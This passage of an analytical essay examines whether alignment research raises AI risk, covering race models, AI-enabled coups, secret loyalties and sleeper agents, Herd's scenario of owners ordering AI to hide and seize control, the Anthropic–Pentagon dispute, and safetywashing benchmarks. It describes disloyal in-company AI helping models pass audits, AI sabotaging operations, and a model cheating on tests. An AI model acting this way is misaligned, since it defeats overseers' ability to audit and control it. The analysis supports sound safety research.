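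Gan describes these inputs as illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose to spend half of their computing power on capability research. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If it is below about 12%, no level of competition makes companies choose the assumed speed. The model therefore illustrates partial compensation in a race, but we can't infer from it that the true offset is about 30%.

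### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Christiano and Habryka suspected that the number of companies ChatGPT drew into the field might matter more than any change in AI timelines. Race models partly support this. In Gan's model, two companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for three companies and 81% for four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms race to build AGI once the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. If an alignment technique makes AI profitable enough to attract another serious competitor, the added rivalry could reduce safety more than the technique improves it.

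In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The teams that take risks are then mostly weak, and when there are many teams, the winner is unlikely to be a weak one.

Some safety work also reveals to companies how capable their rivals are, for instance when an outside evaluator publishes a model's test results. Armstrong and colleagues found this mostly harmful, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but sharply reduce safety to win when they learn they are close. Overall, it finds that a race is safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows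 only its own, unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

In those models, information affects how much risk each side takes to win, and Fudenberg and Koh show that it can also help rivals keep to a shared pace. A firm that develops in secret can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the first row of the pacing table, where g = 0.5 and the hazard is 0.06, pacing can last under their formula only if each firm learns of the other's progress within about 16 months. In the third row, where safety advances at 0.8 and the hazard is 0.03, the firms could tolerate a lag of more than five years because a firm would gain so little by sprinting in secret. Faster safety progress and outside evaluation can therefore partly substitute for each other.

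Trust also affects whether rivals slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once and aren't sure whether their rival will ever stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection of a rival's stop can at first make an early stop harder to achieve, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes easier again.

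### An experiment with people

All these models assume that developers work out their best response to the danger and to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

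The company that had gone furthest won a prize, but a winner that had taken risks could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its choices after the first round did not differ significantly from the other groups' choices once the analysis accounted for how the race was going.

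The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of whether a participant chose unsafe development. In the fullest analysis, for a participant who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. Race position also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both members of a pair had just played safe, a participant who was ahead was less likely to make an unsafe choice, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being ahead was reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

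If people take the same risks at 60% as at 90%, reducing the danger doesn't make them more reckless, and none of the safety gain is lost. This counts against strong risk compensation. But the participants played for small sums over about nine rounds, and a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a reason to pace together because a disaster would ruin both. The influence of a rival's last move does fit their model, in which a firm races if it expects the other to race.

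### What if only careful companies use the new methods?

Some people who want more work on AI policy worry that advances in safety could put a company that ignores them in the lead. In the models above, every company benefits from an advance in safety and may respond by taking more risk. In practice, though, a safety method may require extra computing power and time, and a failed test may force a company to retrain its model. Careful companies will adopt the method and slow down, while careless ones will ignore it. A small lead could then grow, because a company with better AI can attract more investment and use its models to speed up its own research.

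Suppose two companies are equally likely to build a very powerful AI first. The careful one would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it came first, and the careless one 30%, so the overall chance is 17.5%. A new method reduces the careful company's risk to 2%, but using it causes a delay that lowers the company's chance of coming first to 30%. The overall chance of a catastrophe is now 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 30%, or 21.6%. In this example, the method increases the overall risk if it lowers the careful company's chance of coming first below about 45%. A drop of about five percentage points is enough to cancel the benefit because the careful company was already fairly safe.

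This argument applies to methods that cost more than they earn. RLHF, by contrast, made a better product, so even companies with no interest in safety had a reason to use it. The two worries about alignment research therefore mostly concern different techniques. Profitable techniques may speed up every company, while costly ones may slow down only the safety-minded companies, which need slowing least.

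Evidence that this has happened is hard to find. The leading companies' models have stayed similar in capability, even though the companies clearly differ in how much testing they do. Supporters of the argument point out that the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which costs it business with federal contractors. That dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, so it shows that a company can lose business over its principles, but it is little evidence about the cost of alignment techniques.

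The careless company might also respond. When one company in Gan's model cuts its capability research to almost nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of computing power, partly because they no longer fear losing the prize to it. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. But Gan's companies are equally dangerous at any given speed, while the uneven-adoption argument depends on some being more dangerous than others.

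One remedy is to subsidize careful companies so they can keep up, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that this doesn't reliably improve safety unless those companies are much more careful than their competitors. A legal requirement that every company use the method would avoid the problem if the government could enforce it and foreign rivals could not escape it.

### What the models agree on

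In these models, rivals slow down when waiting adds more safety, when precautions delay them less, or when each can rely on the others to slow down too, which alignment research alone can't ensure. In none of the models is it enough that racing ahead has become less dangerous.

The models also all imply that safety research helps most when developers can't respond to it by going faster. This constraint applies to companies at the performance boundary, hostile states that already deploy everything they have, and companies under an enforceable speed limit. The first two cases occur in a reckless world where the starting risk is high. Only the speed limit leaves the final risk low, and in Gan's model it reduces risk far more than a fivefold increase in safety spending does.

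Gan's model and Stafford and colleagues' model differ on developers who are holding back somewhat but could still speed up. In Gan's model, companies that speed up cancel at most about a third of the safety gain, while in Stafford and colleagues' model, states can cancel all of it and end up at greater risk than before. Most companies may not be in this position yet, if Trammell's reader was right that safety concerns were hardly restraining them. If companies began to slow down together, this would become the important case, because a safety advance that mainly made racing less dangerous could lead them to speed up again.

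## Whom does obedient AI make stronger?

A company that wins the race to build powerful AI still has to decide what to do with it, and an obedient system will carry out whatever its owner decides. The forum post *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* explains why alignment research can't remove that decision. Any method that could reliably point an AI at the flourishing of all life could also point it at some other goal, so somebody has to choose the goal. The danger depends partly on how many people get to choose, because a very small group could use AI to take over a country, and if a great many people have the choice, one of them might use it to attack everyone else.

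### Why rulers need people who can refuse

A coup needs soldiers to follow orders, officers to pass them on and officials to keep the state running afterwards, and any of them might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats this dependence as a crucial check on power. In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so hardly anyone attempts a military coup.

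Obedient AI could quickly weaken this check. Suppose a plotter needs the help of twenty officers, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty agree is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If AI that always obeys the plotter takes over fifteen of the jobs, only five officers have to agree, and the chance rises to about 33%. Real officers watch what the others do, so the true figures would differ, but the coup still becomes easier with each person the plotter no longer needs.

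The plotter also doesn't need to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. After a coup, AI could replace people who went on strike against the new ruler. It could also replace the ruler's supporters, who would then have no way to restrain the person they had helped into power.

Forethought's argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. When Forethought's report came out, military AI only followed instructions, and its human operators were responsible for staying within the law.

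### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's first risk factor is open loyalty to a leader. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give them no clear guidance about which comes first. In some situations the robots will therefore carry out illegal orders, including orders that make a coup possible, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

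Better intent alignment makes this danger worse, because the robots do what their operator wants. Audits could test whether the robots refuse certain orders, but only after somebody has decided which orders they should refuse, and that rule is difficult to write. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what is legal, and a robot may know too little about the situation to judge. Commanders will also resist buying a system that might refuse a lawful order in battle.

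A second danger is that somebody could make an AI secretly loyal to one person. Forethought is most worried about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive who has replaced human researchers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually an army might buy systems that take orders from someone outside the chain of command.

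Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. In 2025, Forethought thought that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it would take so much technical effort. This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the research, which Claude has begun to do at Anthropic.

Alignment research can make secret loyalties easier to create and easier to find. A method that makes an AI pursue a goal more reliably can do the same when the goal is hidden. But an AI with a secret loyalty is misaligned with the army or ministry that uses it, so auditors can look for the loyalty much as they would look for a hidden goal that arose by accident in training. Alignment research probably does most to prevent coups by helping auditors find these loyalties.

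The audits have to start early, and auditors need access to the training data, the training code and the model's internals. They may still fail if the company's AI is much more capable than their own. An army that tests a system only when buying it may be too late, because if the AI systems inside the company are already disloyal, they can put great effort into helping the finished product pass.

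The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. A few people with far better AI than everyone else could use it to hack an army's robots, design new weapons or plan an ordinary political takeover, even if the government had never adopted AI. Forethought expects access to narrow as costs rise, as companies keep dangerous models to themselves, and as AI replaces the employees who now need access for their work. Executives could then exempt themselves from the restrictions and might be able to hide how capable their models had become.

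Better alignment makes exclusive access to AI more useful to a plotter, but it may also lead to wider access. Forethought expects companies to wait longer before releasing a model if they are more worried about its safety. Better safeguards allowed Anthropic to offer the public many of Mythos's abilities in Claude Fable 5, but not the strongest hacking abilities, which are among those a plotter would want most.

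| Risk factor | Effect of better intent alignment | What audits can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Makes it worse | Little, unless rules require the AI to refuse some orders |
| Secret loyalty | Makes a hidden loyalty more dependable | Find it, if auditors have enough access and skill |
| Exclusive access | Makes the AI more useful to its owner, but may bring a wider release sooner | Reveal how capable an unreleased model is |

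Plotters might attempt a coup even if alignment research failed. They could unknowingly use a misaligned AI that hid its misalignment well, and perhaps succeed until it seized power from them. Forethought thinks only obvious misalignment would deter them. Research that fixes visible faults therefore removes an obstacle for plotters, while research that exposes hidden faults could deter them by showing that they can't rely on their AI.

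### What happens when many people own obedient AI?

If several companies and governments had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check, which is why Forethought wants capabilities shared among independent organisations. Herd (2024) described in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* how this could also end in disaster. He thinks researchers can probably solve alignment, at least for AI that takes orders, but wrote that he wasn't sure he wanted to continue helping with that work until he better understood the likely consequences.

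Herd expects the first artificial general intelligence to take orders from the people who built it. Instruction-following looks easier to achieve than good values, and it lets the builders correct their mistakes as they go. People who run AI projects also tend to like power and to prefer their own values to everyone else's. Even a weak argument that obedience is safer would give them an excuse to build AI that obeys them, which they wanted anyway.

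The first owner could try to stop anyone else from building a similar system, which people in the field call a "pivotal act". Herd doubts that this will happen if AI improves fairly gradually. The owner would have to sabotage rival projects and monitor the whole world to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try. A government would be more likely to do it, but also more likely to provoke a war.

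More and more people would then own an AI that could improve itself. Herd asks how long it would be before one of these owners told their AI to hide, build up its abilities and take over. The AI could set up automated factories underground, or far from Earth, and prepare until it had an attack that would work. Since whoever strikes first probably wins, each owner has a reason not to wait. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, who play only once and so can't punish a betrayal later.

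Readers disputed the assumption that attackers have such an advantage. One thought biotechnology came closest to Herd's picture but saw no reason to expect the same in every field. Another noticed a tension in the argument. If the first attacker can defeat everyone and stop new rivals from appearing, the first owner could have carried out a pivotal act after all. If that is too difficult, a later attacker shouldn't be able to do it either. The reply was that an attack could be possible but very bloody, so decent owners might put it off and the worst owner might be the one who finally did it.

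Several readers suggested that an obedient AI with superhuman judgement should warn its owner that a war would ruin everyone, and propose a deal. This would help if the owner misunderstood the danger. It would help less if the owner understood the danger but thought they could win, or expected somebody else to attack first.

After the discussion, Herd concluded that none of the suggestions would solve the problem. He thought humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of launching an attack that nobody can stop. With five owners, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is 22%. With fifty owners it is 92%, the same as for five owners over 500 years. Having fewer owners makes an early attack less likely, but long-term safety requires the yearly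 chance to keep falling.

Herd hopes the danger will be obvious to the first people who control such a system. They might declare a worldwide moratorium on further development, use their AI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits so that other governments accept it. They would then have their obedient AI work out how to build an AI with good values, and they would hand control to the new AI before somebody ruthless could take over. Herd asked for help in judging how likely this is. In his plan, intent alignment gives people time to solve value alignment, but the plan also concentrates power in the way that worries Forethought.

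### Recipes for ruin

An owner of obedient AI could also cause a catastrophe without trying to rule anyone. Nielsen presents Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as the idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill most people. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, but he discusses candidates, including an engineered virus and "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and several researchers who had been working towards them have publicly stopped.

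A few people would use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. They made chemical and biological weapons and attacked several times, killing dozens of people and harming thousands, but they were not competent enough to succeed. Nielsen fears that superintelligent AI would give such groups the competence they lack.

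An aligned AI could refuse to help, as today's commercial chatbots usually do, but Nielsen doubts that refusals will hold everywhere. Armies, open-source developers and people who believe in unrestricted inquiry will draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places. Anyone with a copy of a model can also retrain it. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model much more helpful with pandemic agents. One of Herd's readers likewise argued that somebody can easily turn a model with good values into one that merely obeys.

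Nielsen also thinks restricted systems are inherently harder to build than unrestricted ones. Making an AI understand the world as well as possible is a clear goal that developers can test against reality, while making it behave acceptably requires rules that people argue about and keep changing. Methods that make a consumer product polite can also make a military model follow its commanders. Unless one organisation comes to dominate the world, he expects several groups to build superintelligent systems that are each aligned with somebody but have conflicting aims.

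Even an AI that never helps a terrorist could hasten the discovery of a recipe for ruin. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern materials and molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that people could have had the benefits without the danger. An aligned AI that speeds up honest research will also speed up dangerous discoveries closely related to the useful ones.

It is less clear how much of this should count against alignment research. The danger comes from capable AI, which companies would build anyway, so alignment adds to it only by bringing that AI forward or making it more useful. Even Habryka estimated that ChatGPT shortened AI timelines by only a few months. Those months matter if governments would use them to prepare, but they don't affect whether the recipe exists. Nielsen's point about reuse doesn't depend on timing. An army would get less out of AI it couldn't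 control, and published alignment methods help the army whatever its aims.

### Defence, fewer owners and treaties

Nielsen says the best sceptical response to his argument is that people have usually dealt with dangerous inventions as the problems appeared. Governments can screen orders for synthetic genes, control laboratory equipment and use the police and intelligence services, and they will have AI to help them. He adds that somebody in 5000 BCE would have predicted ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, but people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen worries that AI will now advance faster than institutions can.

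Defence can probably keep up better in some fields than in others. Software companies can fix a flaw before criminals find it, but protecting people from a pathogen can require a vaccine, which takes time to make and distribute. Defenders also need alignment, since a hospital or power company can't entrust its network to an AI that might ignore instructions. Alignment research therefore strengthens both sides, but helps defenders more wherever they use AI earlier or more widely than attackers do.

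Keeping the number of owners small would reduce the danger Herd describes but increase the one Forethought describes. Five governments could reach an agreement more easily than fifty companies, but each government's leaders would be tempted to seize full control of it. Forethought advises against merging all AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. One way to ease the conflict is to limit the number of projects but divide control within each. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that security measures inside AI companies apply to senior executives too.

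A treaty could limit the number of owners. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. Herd considers this the closest parallel to his scenario. One of his readers drew a more hopeful lesson from it, arguing that an aggressor faces a stronger alliance when more countries can retaliate. Such deterrence works only if the victims can identify the attacker and survive long enough to respond, and the attacker in Herd's scenario hides until it can prevent both.

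Nuclear treaties also have the advantage that bomb material is scarce. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and at least two people later produced plausible designs for home-made ones. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the material is hard to get. The nearest equivalent for AI is the cost of training. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, so a treaty would have to prevent theft and open release as well as limit training.

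Enforcement might require AI that watches everyone. Herd thinks a loosely cooperating group of AI owners could do this. He also mentions a proposal to protect privacy through encryption, but doesn't know whether it is possible. The inspectors would have great power, and their AI would need to be obedient and free of secret loyalties. A treaty would therefore still need alignment research, and it would make audits by rival states more important.

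### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought openly over who decides what Anthropic's AI model, Claude, may do. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but its bans on the department using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

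Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

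Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The department then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no basis for treating it as a likely saboteur. She noted that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before declaring it a threat. She accepted that the department is free to choose another supplier.

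On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the opinion. The law in that case covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. They said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which applied a narrower law.

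Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and deceit, which would not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation remains in force until the court acts.

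Nobody accused the department of planning a coup, and it asked only for lawful uses. The dispute was also about a contract rather than the model's training. Anthropic could not technically enforce its restrictions on the version of Claude that national security agencies use, or directly see how they used it. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which is a better example of a model refusing officials. Anthropic and the agency worked together to fix the problem.

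The case is still good evidence that a government will put heavy pressure on a company that limits how the government uses its AI. Both disputed uses involve work that once needed many people, any of whom might have objected. Resisting the pressure is also expensive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic gave evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars might be cancelled. If other suppliers accept the terms that one company refuses, the refusal delays the government only until it can switch suppliers.

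### Can value alignment replace the people who refuse?

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse orders that a conscientious person would refuse. Anthropic makes this argument in *Claude's Constitution*. People who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to withhold its help as a soldier or an official might. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether somebody is gaining power through a fair process, whether they remain accountable to courts, elections and the press, and whether they are acting openly.

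An AI that refused reliably could be a stronger check than people. In the earlier example, the plotter had to persuade twenty officers one by one. If a single AI model did all twenty jobs and refused to take part, the coup would fail. But copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so an argument that persuades one copy would probably persuade them all. Forethought expects military leaders to use AI to craft legal justifications to persuade the AI. Buying AI from several suppliers helps, because a plotter would then have to find an argument that works on each supplier's model.

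AI models may also lack the training to refuse where refusal matters most, as in military use. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its generally available models and acknowledges that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. Governments are likely to want specialised models for their armies. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, the government might even have a reason to exclude a company that trained a military model to refuse certain orders. The judges did not decide that question, but they treated Anthropic's influence over Claude's training as part of the risk.

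Many people would rather trust an elected government than a company with such decisions. In an April post quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute supported the government in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that it can't build its product into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

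This objection applies well beyond the Pentagon. Whoever writes an AI's values influences every organisation that uses it, and voters can't remove the staff of an AI company. A company could also write values that serve its own interests, or change them after governments come to depend on its models. Value alignment would then take power from generals and presidents and give some of it to the people who train the AI.

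How much power the AI shifts depends on what it does when it disagrees. If it openly declines to help, the government can still use people or another product, much as it can when a soldier refuses. But a model that sabotages an operation imposes its developer's judgement on everyone, as in MacAskill and Davidson's scenario of the army AI that its government replaced. In its constitution, Anthropic favours open refusal and tells Claude not to resist its overseers through deception or sabotage. Judge Henderson similarly distinguished honest restrictions from subversion.

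Governments could also set some of the rules. Forethought wants them to set rules for their own use of AI, including that it should follow the law and not serve a political party. A legislature could require military AI to refuse the orders that human soldiers must already refuse. Elected representatives would then decide what the AI refuses, and the company would have to build it that way. Outside auditors would still have to check that the finished model follows those rules and has no hidden loyalty to the company, the president or anyone else.

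## Does safety work lend credibility to companies that are racing?

An AI company needs employees, investors and customers, and it needs governments to let it operate. Many of these people worry that powerful AI is dangerous. A respected safety team can reassure them, and the company can then hire, raise money and build faster than it could if they distrusted it. Some critics consider this a serious drawback of doing safety research at the leading companies.

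Safety research can lend a company credibility even if it achieves little, because outsiders can rarely tell how well a safety method works. Reassurance does no harm when a product has become safer. It adds to the danger when people relax more than the research justifies, for instance by assuming that a company with a polite chatbot could also control a much stronger system. Even then, it matters only if those people would otherwise have slowed the company down. It makes no difference to an engineer who would have taken the job anyway, or to a government that never meant to regulate.

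### Safety jobs at racing companies

After ChatGPT's release, Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the leading AI companies, complained to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, about its job board. The board listed vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety and described them as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, though some were in IT support or general software engineering. Ellen thought many readers knew little about OpenAI's part in starting a race, and that the listings included no warning about it.

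Ellen expected the companies to use their alignment work to look safety-conscious. This would help them avoid stricter rules, such as a duty to document the copyrighted material they train on, and recruit talented idealists. People who joined a company to restrain it might end up helping it grow, and the engineers among them might speed it up more than the safety researchers made it safer.

Ellen did not object to all safety work inside these companies. Engineers in other industries usually start by narrowing down what a machine is for and who will use it, and he would have welcomed employees who did the same for AI. But he thought the companies' leaders wanted systems that anyone could use for anything, which would leave safety researchers in almost ceremonial jobs, always trying to catch up with larger models.

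One reader thought that even a ceremonial safety job could be worth taking, because researchers inside a company can see what it is doing and blow the whistle on reckless behaviour. Their colleagues may also take the risks more seriously after spending time with them, and they will already be there if the company's politics change. Ellen thought the case depended on whistleblowing. He could believe that having safety researchers inside did more good than harm if some employees exposed bad engineering practices, but he expected commercial pressure to outweigh their influence if they only talked to their colleagues.

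Oliver Habryka, who argued with Christiano about RLHF, had a similar worry about Anthropic. As he saw it, the company planned to do a lot of capability research, gain influence, and then behave more carefully than everyone else. He thought this could work only if Anthropic's leaders deserved a great deal of trust, and that otherwise the company was one more competitor in an arms race.

### The race to the top

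Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends that plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. They can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its responsible behaviour to compete for talented people. Detailed reports on risk also help the public oversee the whole industry.

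Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has hired thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks these hires to tell the companies they turned down about it. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the press have a similar effect.

This account comes from an interested party and includes no figures, but it supports Ellen's point that a reputation for safety attracts recruits. Amodei thinks that rivals then become safer in order to compete for the same people. But Ellen would expect them to copy whatever impresses recruits, which could be a large safety team with little say over what the company releases.

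Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. By his own standard, the plan succeeds if the overall risk is lower than it would have been without Anthropic. Suppose the existing companies together carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful company then joins them with a 3% risk of its own, and the extra competition raises the others' risk to 24%. The total is now about 26%. Although the newcomer is much safer than its rivals, it can bring the total back to 20% only by persuading them to adopt practices that cut their risk from 24% to 17.5%, or by more than a quarter.

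Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a clear example. Such a sacrifice shows that one company is sincere, but the race to the top also depends on rivals following, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

### When a safety score measures capability

Companies can also reassure people with test results. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether better scores on standard safety tests, called benchmarks, usually reflect progress in safety research. They suspected that many scores rise simply because models become more capable.

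Ren and colleagues started with the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that best captures the differences between models. They treated each model's value on this sum, the first principal component, as its general capability. They then calculated how closely the models' results on each safety benchmark correlated with general capability.

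Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability and the amount of computing power used to train them. These included popular tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. One truthfulness test, for example, asks about common misconceptions, so a model can improve just by knowing more. Scores on tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules, depended much less on capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

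Ren and colleagues warned that the overlap between safety benchmark scores and general capability makes "safetywashing" possible, because a company can build a larger model and present its higher scores as progress in safety. They did not show that companies were doing this deliberately. They proposed that safety research focus on goals that researchers can separate from general capability.

The improvement can still be useful even if the correlation is strong. A patient who asks a chatbot about medicines is safer if it knows more, regardless of which team made the improvement. But it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence about other dangers, such as a model disobeying instructions it has a reason to break. More recent tests often measure such behaviour directly, and newer models don't always do better. In Vaid's experiments, for example, gpt-5.6-luna cheated more often than the older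 gpt-4.1.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, think the industry has changed what "safety" means. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that companies and AI safety organisations use the word in ways that help armies and governments adopt AI that would fail established engineering standards.

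The argument starts with risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop them during the Cold War. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. He thought engineers could estimate the danger, but a democratic society had to decide how much to accept. He considered it a sign of autocracy when technical experts made that decision themselves.

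Starr also thought that autocracies and armies tend to add up harm across the population, so that 365 people disabled for a day count the same as one person disabled for a year. Someone concerned with individuals would consider the second case worse. Democracies mix the two approaches.

Governments have not agreed on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have used their own judgement instead, and that they invoke an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify moving fast. The two researchers call the result "safety revisionism". A safety case, for instance, is traditionally a structured argument that a particular system meets an agreed standard in a particular use. If a company uses the term for a looser argument about a general-purpose model, a military buyer may wrongly think that the model has been shown to meet such a standard. The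 problem could spread to civilian uses, because military standards often influence civilian ones.

The contrast with nuclear engineering is the strongest part of their case. A model that reliably follows instructions in a chat window may still fail unpredictably when it helps choose a target, and no one can infer how often it will fail from the number of alignment researchers its developer employs.

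Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat concern about existential risk as a cause of faster adoption. People also use that concern to argue for holding back. Anthropic's objection to using Claude in combat without human control is the kind of judgement a safety engineer might make, but a company made it, and Khlaaf and Myers West want such judgements to be made through public deliberation.

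### AI workers and their bosses ask for a slower pace

Many employees of the companies that do the most safety work have publicly raised alarm about AI, which would be surprising if safety work mainly reassured people. On 28 July 2026 they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and might then become too capable for anyone to understand or control. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

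The signatories wanted mechanisms for slowing down and left open when anyone should use them. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not call for a stop or a pause. John Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government.

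The number of signers grew over the following days, so reports differ. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 signatures:

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share |
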